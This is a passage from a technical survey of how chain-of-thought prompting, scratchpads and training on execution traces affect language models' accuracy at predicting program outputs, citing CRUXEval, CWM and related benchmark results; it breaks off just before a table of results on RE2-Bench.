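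Dependence between steps can also lower accuracy. In another test by Sinha and colleagues, models received one word per turn and had to report the running total without reasoning. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below half within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have stayed above half for 68 turns. The models' own mistakes were partly responsible. When the experimenters planted wrong totals in the history, later turns became less accurate, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect.

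With Qwen3's built-in reasoning, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier total was wrong. However, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so this result covers only wrong answers in the history. A wrong step in the current chain may still lower accuracy.

### The information account

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* treats the chain C as a channel that carries information from the task X to the correct code Y. It uses conditional mutual information to measure how much the chain is worth:

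I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The formula starts with the uncertainty about the code given only the task and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the chain is also known. A chain of L tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens can take at most V^L forms, so the difference cannot exceed L · log₂ V. For 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is about 3,300 bits. This is only an upper bound on the information a chain could carry, and it is far too loose to rank prompts.

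A chain of thought written from the prompt alone adds no information about the correct program beyond what the prompt contains. The model produces the chain C from the prompt X and some random numbers. Given X, C is therefore independent of the correct program Y, so H(Y | X, C) equals H(Y | X) and the mutual information between C and Y given X is zero. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states as the rule that processing data, at random or otherwise, cannot increase mutual information. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) proves the same result for chains that try to diagnose a pupil's misconception from one question and answer. Such a chain adds no information unless the pupil provides something new. In coding, the new information could be a user's reply or the result of a hidden test.

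A chain from a different model also adds no information for an ideal reader if that model has seen only the prompt, since the reader could simulate that model too. This matters for the code-generation study, where GPT-5-Mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the chains.

In output prediction, the function f and the input 8 fully determine the answer, 32, so H(Y | X) is already zero and no chain can lower it. If a scratchpad makes a model more accurate here, it must do so by helping with computation, putting what the prompt already implies into a form that the next forward pass can use.

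One could keep the formula by defining Y as the code the model actually writes. The mutual information can then be positive, but it measures how much the chain influences the output, not whether the output is correct. For example, a chain that miscounts the loop in f(8) and leads the model to 64 influences the output but makes it wrong.

The theory also has trouble explaining why chain of thought sometimes lowers accuracy. The paper says that irrelevant or invented reasoning can increase uncertainty, which would explain these losses. A single misleading chain can do that, but conditional mutual information is an average and is never negative. The paper equates it with the gain in expected log-likelihood under an optimal decoder, which would ignore a misleading chain, while real models often follow it. The paper's experiments used proxies such as pass@1 and token counts and never estimated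 the mutual information, so their results do not depend on the theory.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a possible repair. Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. To such a reader, a message encrypted with a known public key is as informative as the plain text. Xu and colleagues instead fix a family 𝒱 of predictors that the reader may use, and define uncertainty by the best of them:

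H_𝒱(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) over all f in 𝒱

Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty, and computation can create it. Decrypting a message adds no Shannon information but a lot of usable information. *REV* (2022) uses a conditional version to score how much a written explanation adds. For a chain of thought, that version reads

I_𝒱(C → Y | X) = H_𝒱(Y | X) − H_𝒱(Y | X, C)

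If 𝒱 contains only single-pass predictors, then on the long rotation problems they can only guess among 60 orientations before seeing the chain, which leaves log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits of uncertainty. After seeing it, they can read off the answer, so no uncertainty remains. The chain therefore adds 5.9 bits of usable information but no Shannon information.

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) estimates how much a chain of thought reduces a model's uncertainty about the correct answer. The method gives a model the question, a growing part of the chain and the correct answer, and measures its uncertainty about each token of the answer. The paper presents the result as an estimate of conditional mutual information, but it is better described as usable information because the probabilities come from one particular model.

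𝒱-information is only a partial fix. Its value depends on the choice of 𝒱, and Xu and colleagues require every family to include predictors that ignore the extra input, so a chain can never hurt by this measure either. Describing losses requires analyzing a single trained model as it is. A gain in bits also doesn't translate directly into exact-match accuracy. If a chain raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.30, the model gains almost five bits on that question, but greedy decoding still gets it wrong if another answer has probability 0.40.

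### Predictions for experiments

The serial-computation argument and the error model lead to predictions that exact-match tests can check:

- Gains from written steps should grow with the number of steps that depend on one another. Direct accuracy should fall as a loop runs longer, and it should fall later in deeper models.
- On one-step tasks, written steps should add little. Where a wide circuit could do all the work at once, as with a sum, theory does not require a chain, although current models may still benefit from one.
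- Written steps should lower accuracy where they are unreliable. If direct prompting is right 60% of the time and the chain needs 20 steps, the error model puts the break-even point at q = 0.6^(1/20), or about 0.975. Self-correction would lower that bar.
- Trace exact match should fall faster with length than exact match on the final answer, because a model can recover from an error or reach the answer by another route.
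- Filler of the same length should not reproduce the gains on serial tasks.
- The advantage of an interpreter over written steps should grow with the length of the execution.
- Gains should be smaller when the model writes a program than when it predicts one's output. A model that writes a 100-token function directly already makes 100 passes, and each can build on the code before it. A plan could still help with decisions that the model has to make before the first line.

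## Scratchpad experiments: models that write execution traces

Nye and colleagues tested scratchpads with few-shot prompting and with fine-tuning on traces. Only the few-shot tests measure the effect of prompting alone. Most later work on traces, up to 2026, has relied on training.

The Python experiments used a transformer with about 137 billion parameters and a context of 1,024 tokens, pretrained on web documents and dialogue. Each prompt contained a function, a line that called it, such as `output = f(8)`, and the question "What is the execution trace?" The model had to write the trace line by line, with placeholder strings for functions and other objects that JSON cannot represent. The returned value had to appear under the name `output` in the last state, because the grader looked for it there.

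### Synthetic programs

The synthetic programs use small integers, simple while loops and if statements. There were 400 for training and 200 for testing, each with three random inputs from 0 to 9. The scores are exact match on the output:

| | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11% | 20% |
| Scratchpad | 26.5% | 41.5% |

With few-shot prompting, the scratchpad got 53 programs right instead of 22, a gain of 15.5 points that is too large to put down to chance. But the gain depends on a change to the scoring rule. The few-shot model kept getting the last line of the trace wrong. For a function that adds 2 to 8 and then doubles the sum, it ended with `"v0": 20` where the format required `"output": 20`, so Nye and colleagues accepted the value of `v0` in this one condition. Under the original rule, the scratchpad scored roughly zero, well below direct prompting.

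The relaxed rule is a reasonable way to test whether written steps help a model compute, because it accepts a wrong label but not a wrong value. But a scoring script written in advance would not have detected any of the gain. In the published example, the model also skipped the line that calls the function, so the trace would fail trace exact match even with the right label at the end. Fine-tuning made the relaxed rule unnecessary.

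A simpler few-shot test, on evaluating polynomials, needed no such change. With four solved examples in the prompt, the same model was right 8.8% of the time when it answered directly and 20.1% of the time when it wrote out each term first. In a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, writing out the terms raised accuracy from 31.8% to 50.7%.

### Human-written programs

For MBPP's human-written problems, Nye and colleagues report results only for fine-tuned models. They began with 374 training tasks, then added programs that the model had written. For each task they sampled 80 candidate programs, ran them on the task's inputs and kept those that ran without an error, including ones that did not solve the task. This gave them 17,000 new programs. A program that fails its task still has a correct trace, so it can teach a model how Python behaves.

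The last step added 670,904 traces from CodeNet, a collection of programming contest submissions, and about 9 million examples, each showing a single line of Python and the values of the variables before and after it runs.

| Method and training data | Tasks right | Inputs right | Tasks with exact traces | Inputs with exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, MBPP | 10.3% | 22.0% | – | – |
| Direct, plus generated programs | 5.1% | 12.3% | – | – |
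| Scratchpad, MBPP | 5.1% | 24.6% | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| Scratchpad, plus generated programs | 17.3% | 35.5% | 13.1% | 26.8% |
| Scratchpad, plus CodeNet and single lines | 26.6% | 46.0% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

With the least data, the scratchpad model solved 5.1% of tasks (about 11), while the direct model solved 10.3% (about 22). The scratchpad model was slightly more accurate on individual inputs, at 24.6% to 22.0%. The results differ because solving a task requires getting all three outputs right, and the direct model's correct answers were concentrated on fewer programs.

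Training on the generated programs more than tripled the scratchpad model's task score, to 17.3%, and halved the direct model's, to 5.1%. These two scores are the fairest comparison in the table because both models learned from the same programs. The 26.6% score has no direct-model equivalent because Nye and colleagues did not train a direct model on the extra data.

All these scores exclude the 288 of 500 test tasks whose traces exceeded the model's 512-token limit. Counting those tasks as failures would lower the scratchpad's score from 26.6% to about 11%. A model can still give a direct answer when the execution is too long to trace.

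As predicted, whole traces were harder to get right than final values, but the gap depended heavily on the training data. About a quarter of the correct outputs came with a perfect trace when the model was trained only on the MBPP tasks, compared with about nine in ten when it was trained on all the data. Errors also clustered by program. The model that was right on 46% of inputs solved 26.6% of tasks, but it would have solved only about 10% if its errors on each task's three inputs had been independent.

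### Written steps or extra training signal?

Traces provide far more detail per training example than answers alone, so a model trained on them could have an advantage because of what it learned rather than because it writes the steps at test time. Nye and colleagues tested this on long addition, not Python, by fine-tuning models on scratchpads and then fine-tuning the same models to give the sum directly. The initial scratchpad training brought no significant benefit. This suggests that the models needed to write the steps, although they may have lost what they learned from the scratchpads during the second round of training.

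Later models allow a cleaner test, in which one trained model answers with and without a trace. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, introduced the Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. It learned from traces of more than 120 million Python functions in a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. Its trace format resembles the scratchpad of 2021, except that an ellipsis replaces every value that has not changed. On CRUXEval's output prediction, the finished model scored as follows by value match:

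| What CWM writes | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| The return value only, in trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Reasoning in ordinary language, then the answer | 83.3% | 94.3% |
| A full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |

The same model scored about 20 points higher when it wrote the full trace than when it answered directly, so the training signal cannot explain the whole gain. The trace format alone doesn't help, since the model scored lowest when it had to give the return value in that format without first writing the intermediate steps.

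The table also shows that training can change which format scores higher. Before reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for correct results, traces beat ordinary language by 4 points. The Meta team then rewarded the model for solving coding and maths problems by reasoning in language. Afterwards, language led by 6.6 points, while the trace score had barely changed. Traces were still shorter, averaging 497 tokens against 1,164 for language.

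Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in a similar way but with far sparser traces. Another language model inserts print statements at important points in the program, and the model being trained must reason about and predict each printed value before it gives the answer. Reinforcement learning rewards each correct value as well as a correct final answer. The reward for a correct value is larger if the values after it are also right.

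The resulting model averaged 91.1% on CRUXEval's two directions with the print statements and 84.8% when it had to answer directly without them. On the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks, which use code from programming contests, it averaged 86.5% and 77.0%. This comparison is less controlled than CWM's because the inserted statements change the program by marking which variables matter, and the other model may also break a dense line into several simpler ones. The method also forbids print statements inside loops and discards programs that print more than 10 lines, so it avoids the long executions for which the theory predicts the largest gains.

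Rewarding intermediate values made the steps more accurate. Wang and colleagues compared their model, StepCodeReasoner, with CodeReasoner-7B, which received rewards only for final answers. On output prediction, CodeReasoner-7B got 85.6% of final answers and 63.5% of intermediate values right, while StepCodeReasoner got 91.6% and 80.7%. Exact match on the final answer therefore still overstates how well StepCodeReasoner followed the program.

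### Shorter traces and longer runs

A trace that repeats every variable after every line soon fills the context. *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) compares three formats by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 1.5 million executions. A full scratchpad records all variables at each step, while a compact one records only those that changed. With a dynamic scratchpad, the model receives only the program and the current state, and it replaces that state at each step instead of adding to a history.

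In the dynamic format, the state must include a loop count because, in a loop over `('a', 'b', 'a')` for example, the value `'a'` could be the first item or the last.

| Test | Direct | Full | Compact | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval outputs | 49.3% | 78.7% | 79.7% | 73.3% |
| MBPP functions with nested loops | 47.3% | 64.5% | 77.4% | 73.1% |
| Collatz sequence | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
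| Binary counter | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

All scores are exact match on the output. On CRUXEval's short functions, the full and compact formats scored nearly the same. On functions with nested loops, where correct traces ran to about 60 or 70 lines, the compact format scored 13 points higher. Only the dynamic format handled the longest runs. For one input to the binary counter, the model correctly predicted all 14,055 states in a row. A model with a constant error rate would have to make fewer than one mistake in about 20,000 steps to have even a 50% chance of doing that. However, the same model failed on a smaller input, and the long tests cover only a few inputs to simple, repetitive programs.

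The dynamic format also allows an unusually direct check of the rule that a chain of T steps succeeds with probability q^T. The model predicted 96.3% of individual CRUXEval states correctly and took 8.3 steps on average, so the rule gives 0.963^8.3, or about 73%. The measured accuracy was 73.3%. Some of this agreement must be luck, because programs differ in length and difficulty. The rule fails for the full scratchpad, where the model's 86.4% accuracy per state gives a prediction of 21%, but the measured accuracy was 78.7%. The wrong states must have been concentrated in a minority of traces, as one would expect if an early mistake spoils the states that follow.

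Another way to shorten a trace is to describe it in ordinary language, which can summarize a whole loop in a sentence. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, 2026) had a Qwen model rewrite recorded traces as explanations, then discarded the explanations that ended in the wrong output. Adding about 80 million of these explanations to the fine-tuning data raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on CRUXEval's output prediction from 48.5% to 75.5%.

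Trace data has also spread beyond Python. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) presents a collection of 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces in 14 languages.

### Where trained models still fail

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found that trace length explained only some of CWM's mistakes. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, CWM predicted 85.0% of CRUXEval's outputs correctly by writing full traces, and only 0.8% of its traces reached the limit. Strings were a much larger source of error, making up 73% of the failures but only 46% of the correct outputs.

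Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another, with no loops or branches, to rule out differences in program structure. At a depth of five functions, CWM was right on all 70 tests with numbers, lists and other non-string data. With string functions, its accuracy fell from 75% at a depth of two to 25% at a depth of five. It got the same string functions right 95.3% of the time when they appeared alone. Independent errors at that rate would leave accuracy at about 79% at a depth of five, so compounding alone does not explain the drop.

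Rahmani blames tokenization, because the same characters can become different tokens depending on their neighbours, so a model may fail to find a separator that is in the text. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues likewise traced most of their models' CRUXEval errors to string indexing and basic string operations. A longer trace cannot break a call such as `rsplit` into smaller steps unless someone rewrites the call as a loop. Rahmani made such rewrites and split up nested expressions in the failed programs, which raised CRUXEval accuracy to 90.4% but made the traces longer.

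Long runs failed for a different reason. In a test where each line rearranges the values of five variables, CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because it wrote the wrong next line of code, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and CWM predicted only the values, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps, so copying the right line from the program was harder for it than working out what the line did.

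### What prompting can do without trace training

Most of the gains above came from trained models. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also prompted Llama 3.1 8B, without trace training, to predict the next state in their dynamic format. It predicted the complete state correctly 10.6% of the time, compared with 96.3% after fine-tuning. A model that gets nine out of ten steps wrong would fail on even a short program. Much of the problem may be the unfamiliar format, as it was for the few-shot model that wrote `v0` instead of `output`.

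One way to avoid the problem is to give the model a real trace instead of asking it to write one. *NExT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) did this for program repair. The model received a faulty program, its tests and a recorded execution, with variable values added to the code as comments such as `# (3) n=1; (5) n=2`. The numbers in parentheses show the order in which the lines ran, and an ellipsis replaces the middle of a long loop. This format fitted 95% of the MBPP repair tasks into 2,000 tokens, compared with 60% for the format of Nye and colleagues.

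They then gave six models few-shot prompts with and without chain of thought, and measured how often the repaired program passed its tests. Both kinds of prompt included the traces. On the MBPP repairs, chain of thought made almost no difference on average, 31.3% against 30.9%. On repairs of HumanEval programs, it lowered the average from 56.2% to 48.4%. DeepSeek Coder fell from 57.3% to 30.5%, while GPT-3.5 rose from 70.1% to 75.6%. In PaLM 2's explanations, Ni and colleagues found descriptions of errors that did not occur in the trace. Removing the traces from the chain-of-thought prompts lowered the averages by a further 4 to 5 points, so the traces did help.

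Ni and colleagues gave PaLM 2 faulty programs with their execution traces and had it write explanations and repairs. They fine-tuned the model on the outputs whose repairs passed the tests, then repeated the process. Its pass@1 on MBPP repairs rose from 23.2% to 49.3%. Without traces at test time, it still reached 40.8%, compared with 19.0% for the original model. But a version trained to write only the repair had about the same pass@1 on MBPP, and it scored slightly higher on HumanEval repairs, 44.5% against 42.5%. The explanations mainly made the repairs more varied, which raised pass@10.

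The evidence for scratchpad prompting alone therefore comes mostly from the early few-shot results on synthetic programs and polynomials. These results show that examples in a prompt can be enough when the steps are simple, but they come from a single 2021 model, whose best few-shot score on programs was 26.5%.

### From tracing to writing code

Learning what each line of code does might help a model write better code. Several teams have tested this by comparing how models trained with and without execution traces perform on ordinary coding tasks.

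| Study | Test and metric | Without trace training | With trace training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nye and colleagues | MBPP, any of 80 programs passes | 62% | 54% |
| Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, compact traces | HumanEval, pass@1 | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, compact traces | MBPP, pass@1 | 52.2% | 53.0% |
| *CWM*, 8B models | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | HumanEval, pass@1 | 88.4% | 90.1% |
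| Wang and colleagues | MBPP, pass@1 | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | 18.2% | 19.4% |

The differences are small, apart from the 8-point loss in 2021. That loss may have little to do with traces, since the comparison was with the original model and any narrow fine-tuning might have done similar damage. The gains on HumanEval, 1.8 and 1.7 points, amount to about three problems each. Wang and colleagues report larger improvements of 2.9% to 9.0%, but these are relative to CodeReasoner-7B, which writes code slightly worse than the Qwen model that it and their own model started from.

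The Meta team's ablation is the most informative of these tests because it changed little besides the training data. The team pretrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then continued training on different data mixtures for another trillion. Adding Python traces to a mixture that already contained records of code changes raised CRUXEval output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%, and input prediction from 45.8% to 51.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the score after further fine-tuning went from 18.6% to 18.4%, a difference of one problem. These two scores each have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the test could have missed a small benefit, but not one close to the 29 points gained in output prediction. Adding recorded sessions of a model working on software repositories then raised the SWE-bench score to 22.1%. The model can run code while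 working on SWE-bench problems, so the ability to simulate execution may add little there.

Tracing may help more if the model uses it to check its own programs. Maimon and colleagues had a model write a program for a contest problem, predict its output on the example tests without running it, and then submit or revise it. When models without special training were prompted to use this loop, pass@1 on 282 contest problems fell from 44.7% to 34.1% for Qwen3-32B and from 49.0% to 44.2% for CWM. The models often mispredicted the output and then ignored the feedback.

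Maimon and colleagues trained CWM both to write programs and to predict their output, then had it revise its programs using those predictions. This loop reached 63.2% pass@1, against 60.8% for a version trained only to write programs. The gain came from revision, since first drafts passed only 57.8% of the time. Revising fixed 10.4% of all solutions and broke 5.0%. The loop also used more computation, with an average of 3.3 rounds of writing and revising. Replacing the predicted outputs with real ones from an interpreter raised pass@1 to 65.3%.

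## Predicting a program's output with and without reasoning

Most users cannot train a model on traces, but they can change the prompt and, with some models, how much the model reasons before it answers. Researchers have tested both on output prediction.

### Chain of thought on CRUXEval

Gu and colleagues released CRUXEval in January 2024. They had Code Llama 34B write about 102,000 functions and ran them to get the correct outputs. They then drew the 800 test functions at random from those that passed their filters. Each function was built around a method for strings, lists or dictionaries, so the benchmark mostly tests text and list handling.

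Four models answered with and without chain of thought. The scores below are pass@1 under CRUXEval's assertion check.

| Model | Outputs, direct | Outputs, CoT | Change | Inputs, direct | Inputs, CoT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 38.4% | 39.3% | +0.9 | 39.0% | 39.1% | +0.1 |
| Code Llama 34B | 41.1% | 46.0% | +4.9 | 46.5% | 50.4% | +3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.0% | 63.3% | +13.3 | 49.2% | 49.1% | −0.1 |
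| GPT-4 | 63.4% | 81.9% | +18.5 | 67.1% | 74.8% | +7.7 |

Chain of thought helped more with predicting outputs than with predicting inputs. Gu and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a model can predict an output by following the program from top to bottom. It has to work backwards to find an input, or guess one and check it.

The stronger models also gained more, as expected if each written step can go wrong. CRUXEval functions averaged 8.3 steps in the traces of Armengol-Estapé and colleagues. If errors were independent, GPT-4's 81.9% would correspond to about 97.6% accuracy per step, and Code Llama 13B's 39.3% to about 89.4%. A difference of 8 points per step would therefore produce a difference of more than 40 points in the final score. This estimate is rough because a chain in ordinary language can skip or merge steps.

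### Right answers that turned wrong

Gu and colleagues compared the two prompts function by function and found many functions that Code Llama 13B, Code Llama 34B and GPT-3.5 answered correctly without chain of thought but incorrectly with it. Improvements on other functions cancelled or outweighed these losses, so Code Llama 13B's score barely changed even though many of its answers did. GPT-4 had relatively few losses, particularly when predicting outputs.

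GPT-4 predicted one function's output correctly when it answered directly but incorrectly with chain of thought. The function replaces each run of five sevens in a phone number with `seg`, so the input `'7747777722'` should produce `'774seg22'`. With chain of thought, GPT-4 wrote that the number did not contain five sevens in a row and, reasoning correctly from that false statement, returned the number unchanged. Gu and colleagues found many similar failures, in which the model made a simple mistake about something it seemed to know.

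Some of the flips are probably random. Chain of thought made the models' answers more varied, so a model more often got the same function right on some attempts and wrong on others. The extra variety may also be why GPT-3.5's pass@5 on output prediction rose by 21.1 points, compared with 13.3 for pass@1.

Other mistakes were consistent. GPT-4 with chain of thought failed all ten attempts on 54 of the output questions. In one of them, the function returns `'Half Life'` for most numbers between 0 and 1000 and `'Not found'` otherwise. Given 6173, GPT-4 answered `'Half Life'` instead of `'Not found'`. Gu and colleagues also tried scratchpad-style prompts by hand on this function and on one that checks how a string ends, but GPT-4 still failed in the same way.

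### CRUXEval scores in 2026

The best models now predict nearly all CRUXEval outputs correctly. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 99.10%, so each got about seven of the 800 functions wrong. A better prompt could add less than a percentage point to either score.

The near-perfect scores do not always carry over to new inputs for the same functions. GPT-5.2 fell to 79.61% on the new inputs, and it got all of them right for only 56.14% of the programs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.36% on them, so the new inputs were not much harder in themselves. GPT-5.2 may have seen the original questions in training, since CRUXEval had been public for years, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

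Accuracy has improved much less for direct answers than for answers with reasoning. In *CWM*, Meta's 2025 model predicted CRUXEval outputs with 66.6% accuracy when answering directly and about 94% when reasoning in language first. GPT-4 scored 63.4% with direct answers in 2024. These are different models of different sizes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most of the progress on CRUXEval came from reasoning before the answer.

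In very small models, a low direct score may have little to do with reasoning. The direct prompt marks the missing output with `??`, and in *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder copied those question marks as its answer 98.8% of the time. An instruction-tuned version scored 27.0% on 200 of the functions. A chain-of-thought prompt that only stopped the copying would appear to produce a large gain from reasoning.

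Direct-answer baselines can also be too high, because models sometimes reason in writing before they answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* reports that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from doing this in the "direct" condition. In the paper's own tests, which were not specific to code, 29 open-weight models told to show no working still answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of the 36 models tested, chain of thought gained only 2.7 points over direct answers the model was asked to give, but 16.0 points over direct answers it was forced to give.

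### Longer runs and intermediate values

CRUXEval's functions are too short to test prediction over long executions. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, from October 2026, tests this with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of the cases, 318 use solutions to hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, 22 use contest programs from a second collection, and 30 use textbook algorithms. The other 30 give different inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks.

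Each case has four questions. Two ask for the program's final output, one on an input with a shorter execution and one on an input with a longer execution. The other two use the input with the longer execution and ask for the values of certain variables, either partway through a loop or immediately after it ends.

One of the contest programs has this loop, rewritten here with clearer names:

```python
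zeros = ones = total = 0
for bit in bits:
    if bit == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
```

The short input is `00110`, which makes the loop run five times and gives a total of 9. The long input repeats `01` 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times and the total is 251,502. For the question about the middle of the loop, the program stops after 501 passes, when the total is 63,250 and `ones` is 500.

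Three models answered the questions with reasoning set to high and to off, and GLM-5.3 answered only at high, for a total of seven settings. No model used tools or ran code. An answer counted as correct if it matched the program's true output under the rules described earlier. The scores below exclude the 49 requests that returned no response.

| Setting | Short input | Long input | Inside loop | After loop | Overall |
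|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

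High reasoning raised overall accuracy by 49.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.2 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and 33.1 for Qwen3.8-27B. These gains are much larger than the 18.5 points GPT-4 gained from chain of thought on CRUXEval. Without reasoning, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never got the intermediate values right.

The best setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning, scored 93.0% on short inputs, 77.0% on long ones, and about 65% on questions about the values inside and after the loop. Those last questions are harder partly because the model must get several values right at once.

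On the NetworkX cases, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, all of them about final outputs, and the other six settings answered none correctly. The routine finds a minimum-cost flow through a network, and its control flow is far more complicated than that of a typical program in the benchmark. A more lenient comparison would have added only five correct answers across all seven settings, so strict grading doesn't explain the low scores. The scores are too close to zero to show whether reasoning helps on library code.

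### How length affects accuracy

When the same Python programs received longer inputs, 339 answers in the settings with high reasoning changed from right to wrong and only 26 changed from wrong to right, a net loss of 22.8 points. In the settings with reasoning off, the counts were 189 and 121, a net loss of about 6.6 points.

Complexity theory predicts that written steps should help more as the number of dependent steps grows, but here the gain from high reasoning shrank. Between short and long inputs, it fell from 46.8 to 44.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 72.3 to 56.5 for DeepSeek, and from 69.8 to 31.2 for Qwen. Part of the explanation is a floor effect, since a model that gets 12% of short cases right without reasoning can lose at most 12 points on long ones. Compounding errors probably also reduced accuracy with high reasoning, which fell by nearly 38 points for Qwen, compared with 16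 for GPT and about 20 for DeepSeek, both larger models.

It isn't clear that length itself caused these losses, because a longer input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. The researchers did not vary the number of loop passes alone. In a later analysis, they compared cases within the same kind of question and model setting, and adjusted for the largest amount of data the program held at once. Each doubling of execution length was then associated with an estimated 5% increase in the odds of an error (95% interval, −1% to 11%).

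The link is so weak partly because a model doesn't have to simulate every step. In the contest program above, the long input follows a regular pattern. After each `1`, the variable `ones` is 2. After each `0`, it takes the values 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,000. The total is therefore 500 × 501 + 1,002, or 251,502. A model that uses this pattern can skip 1,002 passes through the loop, which it couldn't do with an irregular input of the same length.

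Joining short functions is another way to lengthen an execution. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Psychic*, fed the output of one CRUXEval function into another and asked models for the final result. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, was right 94.13% of the time on single functions, 79.13% on pairs and 79.25% on chains of three. The smaller reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 82.63%, 74.50% and 72.38%.

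Neither model's results fit the rule that every function has the same independent chance of error. For DeepSeek-R1, the rule predicts 88.6% on pairs and 83.4% on triples. It did worse than that on both, but its accuracy didn't drop further when a third function was added. For QwQ-32B, the rule predicts 68.3% and 56.4%, and it did better. An early mistake may often be harmless in these chains. In one of the published examples, the first function can return only `'space'` or `'no'`, so a model can misread part of its input and still pass on the right value.

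*DuET* (2026) compared two ways for an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, to predict the correct output for a contest problem. The model either wrote a program for an interpreter to run or wrote pseudocode and simulated its execution. Simulation was often more accurate for executions of up to about 100 steps, and the interpreter was more reliable for longer ones.

### What the reasoning setting measures

The October study used the same prompt in all settings, asking for the exact output in a JSON object. It therefore compares a model's built-in reasoning with little or no reasoning. It did not test step-by-step prompting on the same models with built-in reasoning turned off.

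Each provider also decides what "high" and "off" mean and how much computation each setting gets. The researchers could not see these differences, and the study has no token counts. Requests with high reasoning had an hour to finish, while the others had half an hour. GPT-5.6 Sol's "off" setting was actually its provider's minimal level of reasoning, which may help explain why it scored 25.2% while DeepSeek and Qwen scored 8.6% and 6.3%.

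Spontaneous reasoning probably had little effect on the Qwen baseline. Writing out reasoning before the answer would have broken the required format, and Qwen with reasoning off broke it in only 46 of 1,600 responses. DeepSeek broke it in 154.

A small side experiment in the same study did vary the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, with high reasoning, answered questions about 12 difficult programs three times each. It got 24 of 36 answers right both when the prompt asked only for the output and when it asked for a written explanation first. When the prompt also included a hint stating a rule that the program's values always follow, such as a formula linking each pass of the loop to the last, the model got 26 right without the written explanation and 24 with it. The model sometimes stated the rule correctly but misapplied it. Asking for an explanation brought no visible benefit to a model that was already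 reasoning, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Code from real projects

Real software contains custom objects, calls to other functions and outside libraries, which CRUXEval mostly lacks. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, built RE2-Bench, a benchmark drawn from popular Python projects and older test collections. They rated each problem on nine measures of complexity, such as nesting and the number of outside calls, and kept two clearly separate groups, one of low and one of high complexity. No problems from older code-reasoning benchmarks were in the high-complexity group.

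One study tested ten model settings on 500 problems and graded the answers by running them against the program. On average, the models predicted 72.3% of outputs correctly in the low-complexity group and 36.1% in the high-complexity group. They had the most difficulty with nested loops and conditions, and the problems they failed involved longer chains of function calls, on average, than the ones they solved.

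Each model ran with high reasoning and with reasoning off or low. In both cases the prompt included an instruction to execute the program step by step and a solved example with a chain of thought. Liu and colleagues then removed the instruction and the example's chain of thought, but only from the high-reasoning prompts. The table shows the share of outputs that each model predicted correctly.

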